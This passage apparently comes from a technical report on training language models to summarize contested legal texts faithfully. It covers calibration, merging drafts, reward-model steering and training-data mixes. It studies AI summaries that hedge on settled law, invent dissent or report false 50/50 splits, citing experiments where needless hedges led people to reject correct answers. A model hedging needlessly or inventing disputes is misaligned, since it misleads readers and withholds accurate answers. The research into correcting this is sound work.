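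Trained models did clearly better on material like their training data, but their advantage shrank on new material. In the last row, GPT-5.4 with a prompt did slightly better than a trained eight-billion-parameter model. Current models are stronger than any in the table, so an organization with access to one should try a careful prompt first and train only if its tests show that summaries still omit readings.

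Prompts do less to improve a model's stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues told their right-or-wrong model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A prompt is therefore a poor substitute for training or for counting rulings if a summary needs a percentage. To get a model's estimate of how people divide, it is better to ask for the percentage directly. In 98% of comparisons in Ni and colleagues' tests on divisive items, this beat running the model ten times and counting its answers.

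Another method that takes little compute is to write several drafts and merge them. If each draft has a 30% chance of including a minority reading, at least one of five independent drafts will include it 83% of the time. A merging rule that keeps only what most drafts contain would preserve the reading just 16% of the time. A rule that keeps everything would also keep made-up readings. If each draft has a 5% chance of containing one, at least one will get into the merged version 23% of the time, so the merging model should discard any reading without a source.

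Real drafts are not independent. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per patient from a model trained to give one answer, they got about four different ones on average, compared with eight from the model trained to give three at a time. Drafts will differ more if one prompt asks for the best textualist reading and another for the best purposivist reading, or if the drafts come from different developers' models. Fu and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, a system that merges the output of six models trained on different communities' writing. It scored 39 on moral perspectives, the same as GPT-5.4 with a single prompt, which suggests that training models specially to write the drafts may not be worth the effort.

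A second model can also check the finished summary for missing readings. Like a human reviewer, it needs the notes on each source as well as the draft. No published study has tested this on contested legal summaries, but Damani and colleagues tested a related use of a second model, training it to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on new ones, close to the 0.03 and 0.21 they got from training the first model itself. Using a separate model does require running two models.

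Organizations that already use a reward model to choose among drafts can reduce its bias without retraining it. Fein and colleagues gave each reward model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they hedged, averaged the difference in the model's internal activations, and removed that component before the model scored an answer. Afterward, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had not. A legal version would need pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they report a dispute. Removing the whole component could also stop the reward model from penalizing summaries that report a dispute where none exists, so the test has to include settled texts.

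### Correcting for too much doubt

Rewarding a model for reporting disagreement can teach it to report disagreement where there is none. Each failure below is paired with an example and a scoring rule meant to prevent it. These examples and rules are proposals, and none has been tested on legal summaries.

| Failure | Training example | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging on settled law | The fee provision in *Murphy*, with the 2006 ruling among the sources. The model should state the rule alone. | Divide the reward by the number of readings the summary presents as open |
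| Invented dissent | A new duty of "reasonable" testing that nobody has written about. The model should report that no court has ruled. | Subtract points for each reading without a supporting source |
| Fixed 50/50 splits | Two similar disputes, one dividing courts eight to one and the other five to four | Compare the split that readers infer with the real one |
| Stale disputes | The right to an explanation under the GDPR, once with sources up to 2018 and once with the 2025 judgment added | Give no credit for a dispute that a source in the file has ended |

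Unnecessary hedges can lead people to reject correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an AI partner that hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high. About 69% of its hedges were on wrong answers. People accepted its correct answers 49% of the time when it hedged and 87% of the time when it didn't. In another version, the researchers placed hedges only on wrong answers. Acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. The differences between the two versions were not statistically significant overall, so the size of the effect of unnecessary hedges is uncertain.

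False certainty may do more lasting damage than needless hedging. In a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, one group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, while another saw five correct answers with needless hedges. Once the hedges became accurate, the group that had seen needless hedges correctly chose whether to rely on the AI 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the group that had seen confident errors. Each group had only 25 people. Someone who reads a single summary also has no later rounds in which to recover.

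The penalty for an invented reading should reflect how confident the model must be before it includes one. If a real reading earns 1 point and an invented one loses 2, including a doubtful reading raises the expected score only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be real. With a penalty of 9, the threshold rises to 90%, and the model will leave out obscure but real readings. Requiring a quotation from the source is a better first step because it removes many invented readings without training the model to search less.

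Close disputes do little to teach a model not to report a 50/50 split every time. Suppose the correct answer for each training example is the reading of one court chosen at random. If the courts divide five to four, reporting the exact shares gives an expected Brier loss of 0.247 and reporting 50% gives 0.250, so accuracy barely lowers the loss. If they divide eight to one, the losses are 0.10 and 0.25. The training set therefore needs plenty of lopsided disputes.

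The proportion of settled texts in the training data also matters. Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous questions for every clear one to give the model enough training on the ambiguous ones. A summarizer trained on that mix might learn to treat most provisions as disputed. One solution is to start with many contested texts and finish with a realistic mix, choosing the final proportions based on how often the model reports false disputes on a separate test set.

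Models need paired training examples for disputes that have since been settled, because they can otherwise learn to associate a topic with a dispute. If every training summary of the GDPR's right to an explanation reports a scholarly debate, the model may repeat the debate regardless of what the sources contain. Training it on the same GDPR article with and without the 2025 judgment among the sources rewards it for taking the ruling into account. The same method works for a settled question that a new appeals court decision has reopened. Developers should make such pairs for many areas of law and keep some areas out of training, to test whether the model has learned to use the latest authority or has only memorized which disputes are over.
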